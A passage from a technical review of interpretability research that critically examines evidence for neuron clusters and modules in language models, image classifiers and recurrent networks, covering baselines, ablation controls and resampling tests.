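cos(δ₁, δ₂) × cos(h₁, h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the neurons in that block. The second factor compares what the neurons are doing, but the first depends on the predicted tokens.

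Suppose the scoring vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over m alternatives. Two predictions of the same token, with no alternatives in common, have a first factor of m/(m + 1), which is 0.5 with one alternative and 0.91 with ten. For two predictions with no tokens in common, it is 0. Real scoring vectors are not exactly perpendicular. Those for numbers probably resemble each other, which may have helped group the numerical sequences together.

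Michaud and colleagues did not compare their clusters with a grouping by predicted token. The simplest comparison would be the adjusted Rand index between the two partitions. A score near 1 would mean that clustering by gradient had mostly grouped the samples by predicted token. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the method might have split a common token, such as the comma, into several clusters either for good reasons or arbitrarily.

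To tell these apart, the analyst could shuffle all the comma predictions among the clusters while keeping the number of commas in each cluster fixed, and do the same for every other token. Readers who don't know which clusters are real would then rate both versions. If they found equally convincing themes in the shuffled clusters, the themes of the real ones would not be evidence of separate skills. A cluster that contains all the predictions of one token and nothing else would not change, so its theme would give no information beyond the token itself.

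The team also ran a check that did not depend on reading the clusters. Their theory predicts that cluster sizes fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. But word frequencies also follow a power law with an exponent near −1, so clusters based only on the predicted token would probably pass this check too. On artificial data with 500 known subtasks, predictions from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the measured exponent was about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4.

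### Tokens with similar susceptibilities

In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues addressed the problem of surface similarity more directly. They computed what they call a susceptibility for each token and each of 32 components of Pythia-14M:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

The team computed the covariance over many slightly altered versions of the model's weights, sampled by running noisy training steps close to the trained weights. ℓ is the error on the token, L is the average error over all text, and φ is the change in average error when only that component's weights vary. Each token gets a list of 32 numbers describing how the components are involved in predicting it.

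The team linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for sets with low conductance, the share of a set's link weight that leaves it, as in each term of the n-cut. The search starts at a random token and ranks other tokens by how often a random walk from there visits them. It then cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest, removes the resulting cluster and starts again elsewhere. It discards sets of fewer than 20 tokens and regions without a clear boundary, so it does not force every token into a cluster. The 510 clusters average 976 tokens, so they cover about 64% of the 780,000 tokens.

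Susceptibilities reflect more than the token, since the same token can fall into different clusters depending on its use. The asterisk falls into different clusters as a multiplication sign and as a formatting mark, and the dollar sign does so when it opens a mathematical expression and when it closes one. Different tokens also share clusters, such as the variable names "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" after a multiplication sign, or "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

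These examples rule out grouping by token alone, but many of the distinctions are still visible in the surface text. The preceding token or the type of document is often enough to tell a multiplication sign from a formatting mark. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster was 1.23, equivalent to between two and four equally common tokens, so most clusters are not very diverse. A stricter baseline would group tokens by the token, the one before it and the dataset it came from.

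A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. They also read 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that in most of them a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens. Random selection is good practice because hand-picked clusters would be weak evidence about the other 480. Reading random groups of the same tokens would show how often a reader finds such a theme without clustering.

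Gordon and colleagues then compared their clusters with SAE features. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs for three layers of the larger Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features each. A feature counted as unusually active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for the surrounding 60 tokens. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active in at least 80% of up to 30 sampled contexts. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

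Almost all the matched features were unusually active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters, so the matches are not due to features that are active everywhere. They could still be due to features for single tokens, which are common in SAEs. For example, three clusters for the word "and" after commas or list items all match the same SAE feature. This confirms that both methods pick out "and", but it does not support dividing it into three clusters. Comparing each cluster with random sets of the same tokens from outside it would show how much of the 50.8% match rate comes from token identity alone. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate.

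Better evidence comes from a cruder version of the method, which altered the trained weights with plain random noise. This still produced 288 clusters, but they were smaller, contained fewer different tokens, and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks as the main analysis had. The sampled weights therefore add something that simple noise does not.

The clusters also persisted in larger models. When the team rebuilt the graph from the susceptibilities of Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the original clusters had conductances well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Because random sets mix unrelated tokens, this comparison again does not show how much token identity contributes. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters.

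### Telling real clusters from decoys

Another experiment from 2026 used a test with right and wrong answers instead of free reading. It sorted nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 64 clusters with k-means, then repeatedly split these in two until there were 2,048. In each of 500 trials, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged two sets of 20 short texts, with one token marked in each text. The real set came from a single cluster, while the decoy set had one text from each of 20 other clusters.

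The judge picked the real set about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% of the time for the features of an SAE with 65,536 features. Guessing would give 50%. If the judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the real set, these scores mean it recognised about 94% of the clusters and 58% of the features.

The comparison with the SAE is uneven, as the experimenter acknowledges. Each cluster's 20 texts were those closest to its centre, which with 64 clusters meant the closest 0.01% of about 161,000 candidates. An SAE feature had about 39 candidates on average, so its 20 texts included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. A fair comparison would draw texts from the same part of each distribution, or at random from all candidates.

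The decoys are also easy to spot. If the real set has 20 copies of the word "in" and the decoy set has 20 different words, the judge can pick the real set without understanding the contexts. Decoys with the same marked tokens as the real set would make the test harder and more informative. For example, the finest clusters included one for "in" after a verb, one for "in" in medical texts and one for "in" at the start of a sentence. A judge could try to tell one of these clusters from a mixture of all three.

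Even a harder decoy test would not show that the clusters are separate. The test measures whether the members of a cluster resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data, and k-means produces clusters with that property even when it divides a continuum.

The same experiment tested whether the cluster centres carry information that the model uses. It replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with one that pointed towards a cluster's centre and was as far from the overall mean as the original. With a centre for the token "org", the model continued a program that had reached "import java" with packages from the "org" family. With a centre for full stops, it continued a sentence broken off after "was" with a capital letter.

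So with the new activation, the model continued as if the cluster's typical token had just appeared in its input. But these are only two examples, and an activation copied from any single full stop might have had the same effect. A more demanding test would use two clusters for the same token, such as two of those for "in", and check whether their centres lead to different continuations.

### Description scores for random networks

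Researchers often score descriptions automatically so that they can evaluate thousands of features or clusters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good average score shows that a network has learned anything. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

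- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that the model could not recognise tokens at all.

Llama-3.1-70B wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the marks in a set of texts were on the tokens that activated the feature. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

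For Pythia-6.9B, the average scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Individual features varied a lot. Sixteen examples from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, and examples from the control scored around 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. For two of the models, training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

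The random networks score well because their layers preserve token identity. Many of their features are active on one word, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks", so a description that mentions the word is easy to write and accurate. The describing model can also read too much into such a feature. One such feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description referred to people or entities with authority over something.

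A description can be correct whether or not the network learned the pattern it describes, so a high average score does not show that the descriptions capture learned computation. These results do not imply that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion.

Heap and colleagues also found that the entropy of the tokens on which each feature is most active does distinguish trained networks from random ones. This entropy is low for single-token features. It rises in later layers of trained models but stays low in random ones. Descriptions of the random networks' features also tend to get worse as the variety of tokens grows. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

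An analyst who reports that 90% of the clusters have accurate labels should also cluster a random version of the network and label those clusters in the same way, for comparison. The analyst should look most closely at clusters with many different tokens, because trained and random networks differ there.

### Modules matched to cognitive domains

Categories fixed in advance avoid the problem of flexible names. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from neuroscience. Different networks in the human brain support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues collected 46 tasks from these four domains: 8 on language, 20 on arithmetic, logic and code, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They asked whether tasks from the same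 domain depend on the same neurons in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are", while "The key on the table" requires "is". The team scored each neuron's contribution as

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

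where the gradient shows how the model's preference for the original answer would change with that neuron's activation. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

The Jaccard overlap between these sets averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. For sets of equal size, this means that two tasks from the same domain shared about 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains about 6%. The domains are therefore clearly distinguishable, but even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than the 0.1% expected for random sets of this size. The contrast depends on the cut-off. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times as high as overlap between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

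Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by their shared neurons without using the domain labels. Cutting the resulting tree into four groups gave an ARI of 0.78 with the four domains. Agreement this high was very unlikely when they shuffled the labels among the tasks.

An obvious alternative explanation is that tasks from the same domain simply have similar prompts. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. To test this, the team measured prompt similarity in four ways, from shared words to sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. They clustered the tasks by each measure and also fitted the regression

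overlap = a + β × (same domain) + γ × (prompt similarity)

to all 1,035 pairs of tasks. "Same domain" is 1 or 0, and the overlap is in standard deviations. The coefficient β thus estimates how much more overlap two tasks have if they belong to the same domain and their prompts are equally similar.

| Similarity between tasks | ARI with the four domains | β after controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
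| Shared neurons | 0.78 | – |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The shared neurons recovered the domains much better than any of the four measures of prompt similarity did. β stayed above zero in every case, but it fell to 0.14 when the control was sentence embeddings, the richest of the four measures. Without any control, the difference between pairs within and across domains was at least 0.68 standard deviations in each model. The two figures are calculated slightly differently, but they suggest that sentence meaning overlaps with most of the domain effect.

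It is hard to say how much of that overlap is a confound. Tasks that need the same kind of reasoning naturally have similar meanings, so the regression may remove some of the effect it is meant to measure. It also leaves some of the confound in place, because one average vector per task captures prompt similarity only roughly.

The controls for surface similarity also cover only the prompts, although the neuron scores depend on the gradient of a preference between two answers. All nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, for example, so neurons that promote numbers would contribute to each of them. The predicted token causes the same problem in the quanta clusters. Similar answers probably do not explain all of the shared neurons, because logic and code tasks have quite different answers and still share neurons with arithmetic. A further regression that includes answer similarity would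 help settle this.

The team's other control was GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that fails almost all the reasoning tasks. The same analysis separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not clearly separate those three from each other, so the prompts and method alone do not produce the four domains. But GPT-2 also represents meaning less well than the large models, so the difference may not be due to reasoning ability. A better control would be a model that understands the prompts as well as the large models do but cannot solve the tasks.

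The choice of tasks may also make the domains look more separate than they are, because all 46 tasks were designed to fit one of the four domains, with little in between. Word problems about moving objects would combine arithmetic with physical reasoning, and questions about fair prices would combine it with social reasoning. If such tasks had intermediate overlaps, the four groups would be regions of a continuum. Han and colleagues also note that many of the tasks have never been tested in brain scans, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

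The earlier study that divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10 or 20 modules named the modules after forming them, so its labels, such as "Algorithmic Programming", were unlikely to conflict with the groups. Han and colleagues set their domains before clustering, so the clusters could have failed to match them. This makes the agreement they found stronger evidence for the labels. But they clustered tasks, not neurons, and one neuron can be among the top neurons for tasks in several domains, so their result does not show that the neurons themselves form separate groups.

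The two studies also divide abilities differently. Han and colleagues group programming with arithmetic and logic, while the other study gives it its own module. These results may be compatible, because Han and colleagues looked for four groups and the other study for ten or more. Cutting Han and colleagues' tree into more groups might separate code from arithmetic. They also found that tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic in words and in symbols, rely on the same neurons.

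### When clusters and human categories disagree

A cluster can be real without matching any category people would think of. Pythia-14M has a cluster for the letters "HOU" after a slash in the email addresses of Enron, an energy company whose emails are in the training data. It has another for line breaks in text with a fixed line length. No list of linguistic or cognitive categories would include these, but both regularities help predict the next token.

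Clusters can also disagree with human labels because the two differ in level of detail. In the networks trained on finite automata, many clusterings were finer than the true states but consistent with them. Before rejecting a cluster for a poor match, the analyst should check whether it covers part of a category or combines several.

Sometimes the description is at fault. Gordon and colleagues' list gives no description for cluster 84, perhaps because it has no theme or perhaps only because nobody found one. An automatic description of a feature can also miss a pattern that is obvious when related features are viewed together, as happened with the cooking features that Lim and colleagues found in GPT-2.

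A mismatch counts against the label. If a paper claims that a cluster handles social reasoning, but the cluster's neurons matter equally for arithmetic, the claim is wrong. The cluster may still appear again when the clustering is repeated on new data, and it may still have a consistent effect on the model. Researchers can test both properties without naming the cluster.

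## Ablating and replacing clusters

A cluster may have a clear theme but play no part in the network's predictions, or be essential to them even though nobody can describe it. Researchers therefore change the cluster and record what happens to the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if removing the group changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the researcher removes everything else in some part of the network, such as the layers that contain the group.

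A group can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa. If two groups do the same job and either is enough, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If a calculation has two steps and a different group performs each, both are necessary but neither is sufficient. A group that fails a necessity test may therefore just have a backup, and one that passes may perform only a small part of a long calculation.

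Researchers usually remove a neuron by setting its activation to zero, which can do damage unrelated to anything the neuron detects. Suppose a neuron outputs between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input. It carries almost no information, but training has adjusted the next layer to a value near 5, so setting the neuron to zero shifts all of that layer's sums. Setting it to its average activation would do almost no harm.

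Ablation does more damage when it removes more neurons, and the damage varies by layer, so the control has to be random groups of the same size from the same layer. Suppose removing a cluster of 100 neurons lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. If removing random groups of 100 neurons from the same layer lowers it by 15 points on average, the cluster matters less than a typical group of its size. For a cluster that spans several layers, each random group needs as many neurons from each layer as the cluster has there.

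Even with this control, the neurons in a cluster are more similar to each other than those in a random group. If a layer of 100 neurons consists of four copies each of 25 different neurons, removing a cluster of four copies deletes one function completely. Removing four random neurons would do this only about once in 157,000 draws. Ablating the cluster would therefore have a much larger effect than ablating random groups, although the cluster is one neuron repeated four times and not a module with cooperating parts.

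### Clusters in image classifiers

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiments that Filan and colleagues left out of its companion, their 2021 paper on clusterability. Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide the neurons of several image classifiers into 16 or 32 clusters. They linked neurons either by the weights between them or by the correlation of their activations, and clustered either the whole network or one layer at a time. They split any cluster that spanned several layers into one piece per layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

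They measured two properties. Importance is the loss of accuracy on test images after removing the group. Coherence is the degree to which the group's neurons respond to the same thing, and they estimated it in three ways:

- **Class range:** the accuracy loss for the worst-affected class minus the loss for the least-affected class. A group that serves one class should have a wide range.
- **Visualisation score:** how strongly a single image can drive the whole group. An optimiser adjusts the pixels to make the group's summed activation as large as possible.
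- **Output entropy:** how undecided the network is about the class of that optimised image. Low entropy suggests that the group belongs to one class.

To combine the results for a network's n clusters, Hod and colleagues ranked each cluster among its random groups. If r of the 19 random groups did more damage than cluster i, the cluster's percentile is pᵢ = (r + ½)/20. The Fisher statistic is

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ.

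A cluster that ranks above all 19 random groups contributes 3.69, and one that ranks below all of them contributes 0.03. If clusters are no different from random groups, all 20 ranks are equally likely and F averages 0.98. Higher values mean that unusually many clusters rank near the top.

The second summary, the effect measure, is the average over clusters of

2x / (x + μ),

where x is the cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. It is 1 if the two are equal, and can range from 0 to 2.

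The table shows both summaries for clusters based on activations across the whole network.

| Network and images | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Visualisation score: Fisher | Class range: Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.46 | 0.883 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.73 | 1.078 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 0.926 | 2.34 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 1.129 | 1.82 | 0.63 |
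| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.979 | – | 0.92 |

The MLPs trained on MNIST have a Fisher statistic of 1.46, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, so their clusters seem to be more important than random groups. But their effect measure is 0.883. If every cluster had the same ratio x/μ, removing a cluster would therefore do only 79% as much damage as removing an average random group.

Both numbers can be right. Suppose that 7 of 20 clusters each do twice as much damage as their average random group, and more than any of their 19 random groups. The other 13 each do half as much damage as the average, and less than 15 of their 19 random groups. The Fisher statistic is then 1.46 and the effect measure is 0.90. The logarithm in the Fisher statistic gives great weight to the seven clusters at the top and very little to the 13 near the bottom.

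Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive, because the method has found some specialised clusters even if the typical cluster is not specialised. This is reasonable if the aim is to find groups worth a closer look. However, the Fisher statistic also rises when clusters vary more than random groups do. If half the clusters do better than all their random groups and half do worse than all of them, the statistic is 1.86. Partitioning neurons by the size of their weights could produce this pattern without separating any functions.

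By the paper's threshold, the Fisher statistic for importance was significant in 19 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method, but the effect measure was below 1 in 12 of those 19. Only VGG-16 had clusters that were clearly more important than average under all four clustering methods.

The clusters were coherent by visualisation score in 15 of 20 combinations, but never in the small CNNs. For clusters based on activations, part of this success follows from the clustering method, since neurons whose activations rise and fall together are easier to activate with one image. The results for clusters based on weights are more informative, and these clusters were also coherent in the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet.

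Clusters were rarely coherent by class. The class range was significantly high in 2 of 20 combinations, and the output entropy was significantly low in 4 of 20. In all 20, the average effect measure for class range was below 1, so removing a cluster usually hurt performance more evenly across classes than removing random neurons. This does not rule out specialisation, because a group that detects fur or wheels would affect many classes at once.

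Hod and colleagues also considered whether redundant neurons could explain their results. Dropout encourages redundancy, so they repeated the tests on VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty. Clusters still tended to be more important than random groups under three of the four methods, which suggests that redundancy is not the whole explanation. The paper reports a similar result for visualisation scores, but its figures there match those of the ablation test almost digit for digit. This is probably a copying error, so only the ablation result can be used as evidence.

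In the "halves" task, a network adds two digits shown side by side. Low n-cuts had not established that different clusters processed different digits, so Hod and colleagues drew the pixels that correlated with each cluster in the first layer. Almost every cluster correlated mainly with pixels on one side of the image, a pattern that was clearer than in random groups. This is evidence that clusters in that layer specialise in different digits, though the comparison relies on judging pictures by eye.

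### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

The clusters that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B in November 2026 are much smaller, and the tests are stricter. Their method, neuron community discovery, first scores each neuron at the last token of a prompt by multiplying its activation by the gradient. This gives a quick estimate of the effect of removing the neuron. As a check, the team scored neurons on addition problems, and the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 that an earlier study had linked to addition.

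For each prompt, the method selects the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. It links two neurons if it selects both on at least five prompts and the z-score of that count is at least 8. The Leiden algorithm then partitions the graph at six resolutions, with γ from 32 to 1,024. The team pools the results and keeps clusters of up to 128 neurons. It sets aside 17 "always on" neurons, each selected on more than 20% of prompts.

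The causal tests use another ten million prompts. Each test concerns a set S of layers that contain neurons from the cluster, and measures how far an ablation shifts the distribution over next tokens in KL divergence:

- **Cluster necessity:** removing the cluster's neurons in S shifts the distribution by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** removing all other neurons in S, apart from the always-on ones, shifts it by at most 0.2.
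- **Layer necessity:** removing every neuron in S, apart from the always-on ones, shifts it by at least 0.7.

With natural logarithms, if the model is certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability drops to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means that it drops to about 82%. Layer necessity matters because if the layers in S hardly affect a prediction, the prediction will survive whichever neurons the researcher keeps there, so any cluster would pass the sufficiency test.

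Keeping the always-on neurons probably avoids some of the damage that zeros cause, since these neurons resemble the one that always outputs about 5. But it also means a cluster is sufficient only in combination with them.

A prompt counts as explained if at least one cluster passes all three tests on at least one set of layers. The clusters explain 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Clusters with 16 or fewer neurons explain about 6.7%, so most of the coverage does not depend on the largest clusters. The clusters range in size from two neurons that make the word "fraction" less likely to 42 neurons that take part in multiplication and division.

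### Shuffled clusters and the choice of resolution

Each prompt has many chances to pass these tests by luck, because there are thousands of clusters and the team tries every unbroken stretch of a cluster's list of layers as the set S. A cluster with neurons in six layers has 21 such sets. The baseline has to account for this search.

Shilov and colleagues built a control by randomly swapping neurons between clusters within each layer. The shuffled clusters have the same sizes and layers as the real ones, and each neuron belongs to as many clusters as before. Both sets go through the same tests on the same prompts. In a smaller experiment, with clusters built from one million prompts, the real clusters explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%.

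This control is stricter than using random neurons from the same layer, because every neuron in the shuffled clusters is influential on some prompts. The real clusters explain more than three times as much as the shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the grouping matters. The baseline may be slightly low, because the shuffle left out clusters that had explained no prompts, giving the shuffled set fewer chances to explain a prompt.

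The 2.91% may not be entirely due to chance either. If a single neuron accounts for most of a layer's effect on some prompt, any cluster that contains it can pass for that layer, regardless of its other members. Real clusters can pass in the same way, so some of the 9.94% may reflect important single neurons rather than groups.

Coverage over several layers does not fully solve this problem. A single cluster explains at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. But the tests treat S as a whole, so a set of four layers can pass even if one layer is crucial and the other three barely matter. Applying the four-layer rule to the shuffled clusters would show how often this happens.

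In the same experiment, the team also ranked neurons by activation alone, without the gradient. The resulting clusters explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, less than the shuffled clusters did. Whether neurons are strongly active together is thus a poor guide to whether they jointly determine a prediction. This fits the mismatch Lange and colleagues found in small networks between how neurons respond and what they affect.

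To choose the resolutions, the team tried 14 values of γ and all 16,384 ways of combining them. The best single value, 256, explained 5.74% of prompts. The best pair explained 8.13%, the six values in the main analysis 10.28%, and all 14 together 10.37%. The same six values came out best on the discovery prompts, so selecting them on the held-out prompts did not inflate the result. These results also show that adding more resolutions would not help much with the other 90% of prompts.

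### Redundancy in the cluster for "an"

The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" belong to a cluster that passes the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which end in the article "an". On a separate random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's top word, which averaged 0.57, by an average of 0.42. Some prompts were unaffected, such as those that end in "to give you an", where the set phrase probably determines the next word.

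Removing only these six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99, compared with 3.15 when the team removed all neurons in the six layers except four always-on ones. The effect was probably larger because the neurons left behind promote words that fit the sentence except for its article. In one example, the model's prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". The size of an ablation effect therefore depends on the neurons that remain as well as on what the removed neurons did.

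The cluster has six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The team then tested all 64 subsets of these neurons on 100 prompts where the cluster passes, removing the rest of those six layers except the always-on neurons.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
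| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, yet removing it from the full cluster changes almost nothing. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which several neurons push towards the same words and no single one is needed.

This redundancy makes the cluster's exact membership uncertain. Adding an irrelevant neuron would not make the cluster fail either, because the tests don't penalize extra members below the limit of 128. Other clusters are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

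### The prompts left unexplained

The method leaves nearly 90% of prompts unexplained, and for the rest it usually accounts for only some layers. Many predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons. The method can also miss small groups. It considers only the last token, so if some neurons read the numbers in "2+5=" and others add them at the equals sign, it cannot link the two groups. Each partition also puts a neuron in only one cluster, which breaks up groups that share neurons.

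Some prompts would fail the layer necessity test with any choice of clusters, because removing whole layers shifts the prediction by less than 0.7. Reporting coverage only for prompts where at least one tested set of layers is necessary would separate these failures from failures of the clustering.

The clusters that pass also differ in how many prompts they explain. Grammar clusters make up only 2.9% of the classified clusters but account for 15.3% of the explained prompts, while common phrases make up 42.3% of the clusters and account for 31.3% of the prompts. The method more easily finds frequent patterns with one precise answer, so the results provide little evidence about how the model handles rarer or more open-ended text.

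### Resampling a network with and without clusters

Ablation can show that particular neurons matter, but not that they form a separate cluster. Suppose a layer's neurons form a smooth gradient, from those that carry mostly input A to those that carry mostly input B. If we split the gradient in the middle and remove the half nearer A, predictions that depend on A will suffer more than if we removed a random half. The half nearer A therefore passes the test as a "cluster", even with the right control, although the gradient has no gap.

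Research on recurrent networks offers a more direct test. It replaces all the neurons with new ones that preserve either the clusters or only the overall statistics, and then checks whether the network can still do its task. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the Roles of Dimensionality and Cell Classes in Neural Computations*, studied networks built for this purpose, in which the weight from neuron j to neuron i is

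Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σᵣ mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾.

N is the number of neurons, and r runs over a small number of terms, which is called the rank of the network. Each neuron has one m and one n per term, plus one weight for each external input. A rank-one network with four inputs therefore needs only six numbers per neuron, so each neuron is a point in six-dimensional space.

The researcher trains the network and fits a normal distribution to its cloud of points. Drawing N new points from this distribution gives a new network with the same means, variances and correlations but no subpopulations. The researcher then repeats this with a mixture of two normal distributions, then three, and so on. If the network drawn from a single distribution performs the task, the task does not require clusters. If only networks drawn from mixtures succeed, the single distribution leaves out something the task requires.

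New neurons can replace the old ones because neurons influence the network only through averages. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) showed in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* that R collective variables describe the dynamics of a rank-R network. Each variable changes according to the average over neurons of n times the neuron's output. In a large network, this average depends on the distribution of the points and hardly at all on which points were drawn.

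Beiran and colleagues also proved that the number of populations limits what a network can do. A network with one population can have at most two stable resting states, whatever its rank, but a network of rank R with enough populations can approximate any system of R variables over a limited range.

Their equations show why some tasks need more than one population. Consider a task with two inputs, A and B, and a context signal that determines which one the network should report. If the populations are centred on zero, input A reaches the collective variable with strength

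Σₚ αₚ gₚ cₚ(A),

where αₚ is population p's share of the neurons and cₚ(A) is the covariance, within that population, between the weights from A and the values of n. The gain gₚ is how strongly the population's outputs respond to a small change in input. A context signal can lower the gain by pushing neurons towards the flat part of their response curve.

With a single population, A and B have strengths g·c(A) and g·c(B). Context can change g but not the ratio between these strengths, so the network cannot favour A in one context and B in the other. With two equal populations, one can pass on A and the other B. If context A sets their gains to 0.9 and 0.1, A gets through nine times as strongly as B, and context B can reverse the gains.

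*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) applied the resampling test to a task of this kind, modelled on an experiment with rats. Each sound had a pitch and a location, and the context determined which of them mattered. A trained rank-one network solved the task perfectly. Resampled networks with one or two populations performed poorly, while those with three performed about as well as the original. Two of the three populations each passed on one feature in the context where that feature mattered, and the third passed on neither.

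Two gating populations would in principle be enough for the task, as in the example above. The resampled networks probably needed a third because the trained network had many neurons that did not gate either feature, and including them in the other two populations would blur those populations' statistics. The test therefore measures how many populations are needed to reproduce this trained network, which can be more than the minimum for the task.

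Barbosa and colleagues used the model to predict a similar division among neurons in the rats' auditory cortex and found it in the recordings. This is stronger support than the resampling alone, because the populations led to a successful prediction about data from outside the network.

### What resampling can and cannot detect

The network drawn from a single normal distribution is the same covariance-matched surrogate used in the null comparisons, but here the test is whether it can still perform the task. If this cluster-free surrogate fails, that is evidence that the original network uses structure beyond its overall correlations. Neither a clustering score nor an ablation can provide this evidence.

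Failure does not establish that the populations have gaps between them, because a smooth but curved cloud can also need several normal distributions to approximate it. Populations can even share a centre and differ only in shape, like the two strokes of an X. Such a division can be essential to the task, but k-means would miss it because it separates groups by their centres.

Clustering by activation could miss it as well. In the model of the rats' task, neurons in both gating populations responded to both features. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, explain that simple networks for such tasks need clusters in their connections but not necessarily in their responses. If the output weights start large, training changes little besides those weights, and the responses to the two inputs remain a random mixture. If they start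 small, training also changes the input weights, and clusters appear in the responses. Failing to find clusters in activations is therefore weak evidence that the network does not depend on clusters.

Some tasks need no clusters of either kind. Ostojic and Fusi describe networks that sort random patterns using random input weights and trained output weights. Clustering the middle layer of such a network would still return groups, even though a single cloud of neurons is enough for the task.

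Resampling would be hard to apply to a language model. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, so fitting a single normal distribution to one layer would require estimating about 75 million variances and covariances from 14,336 neurons. A language model also relies on specific neurons, such as those for "an", and new neurons with the same statistics would not reproduce them. Resampling from any small number of populations would therefore almost certainly fail, and the failure would reveal little about clusters.

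A milder version replaces activations instead of neurons, as in the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that moved an activation towards a cluster's centre. The replacement also needs testing on new inputs, because it can work on the data used to form the clusters but fail on other data.

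## Re-examinations that overturned or narrowed findings

Some published findings changed when researchers ran a check that the original study left out. Filan and colleagues, for example, narrowed their own claim about modules after testing more kinds of network. Other checks have overturned or limited claims about recurrent networks, stable SAE features and simplified transformers.

### Automata read off recurrent networks

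A recurrent network trained to recognise certain strings might work like a finite automaton. Around 1990, researchers tested this idea by clustering the network's hidden states. They treated each cluster as an automaton state, recorded which cluster the network moved to after each symbol, and took the resulting automaton as a description of what the network had learned.

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that an automaton extracted by clustering a network's hidden states can be an illusion. Two situations count as the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering groups hidden states that are close together, but close hidden states can lead to different outputs later.

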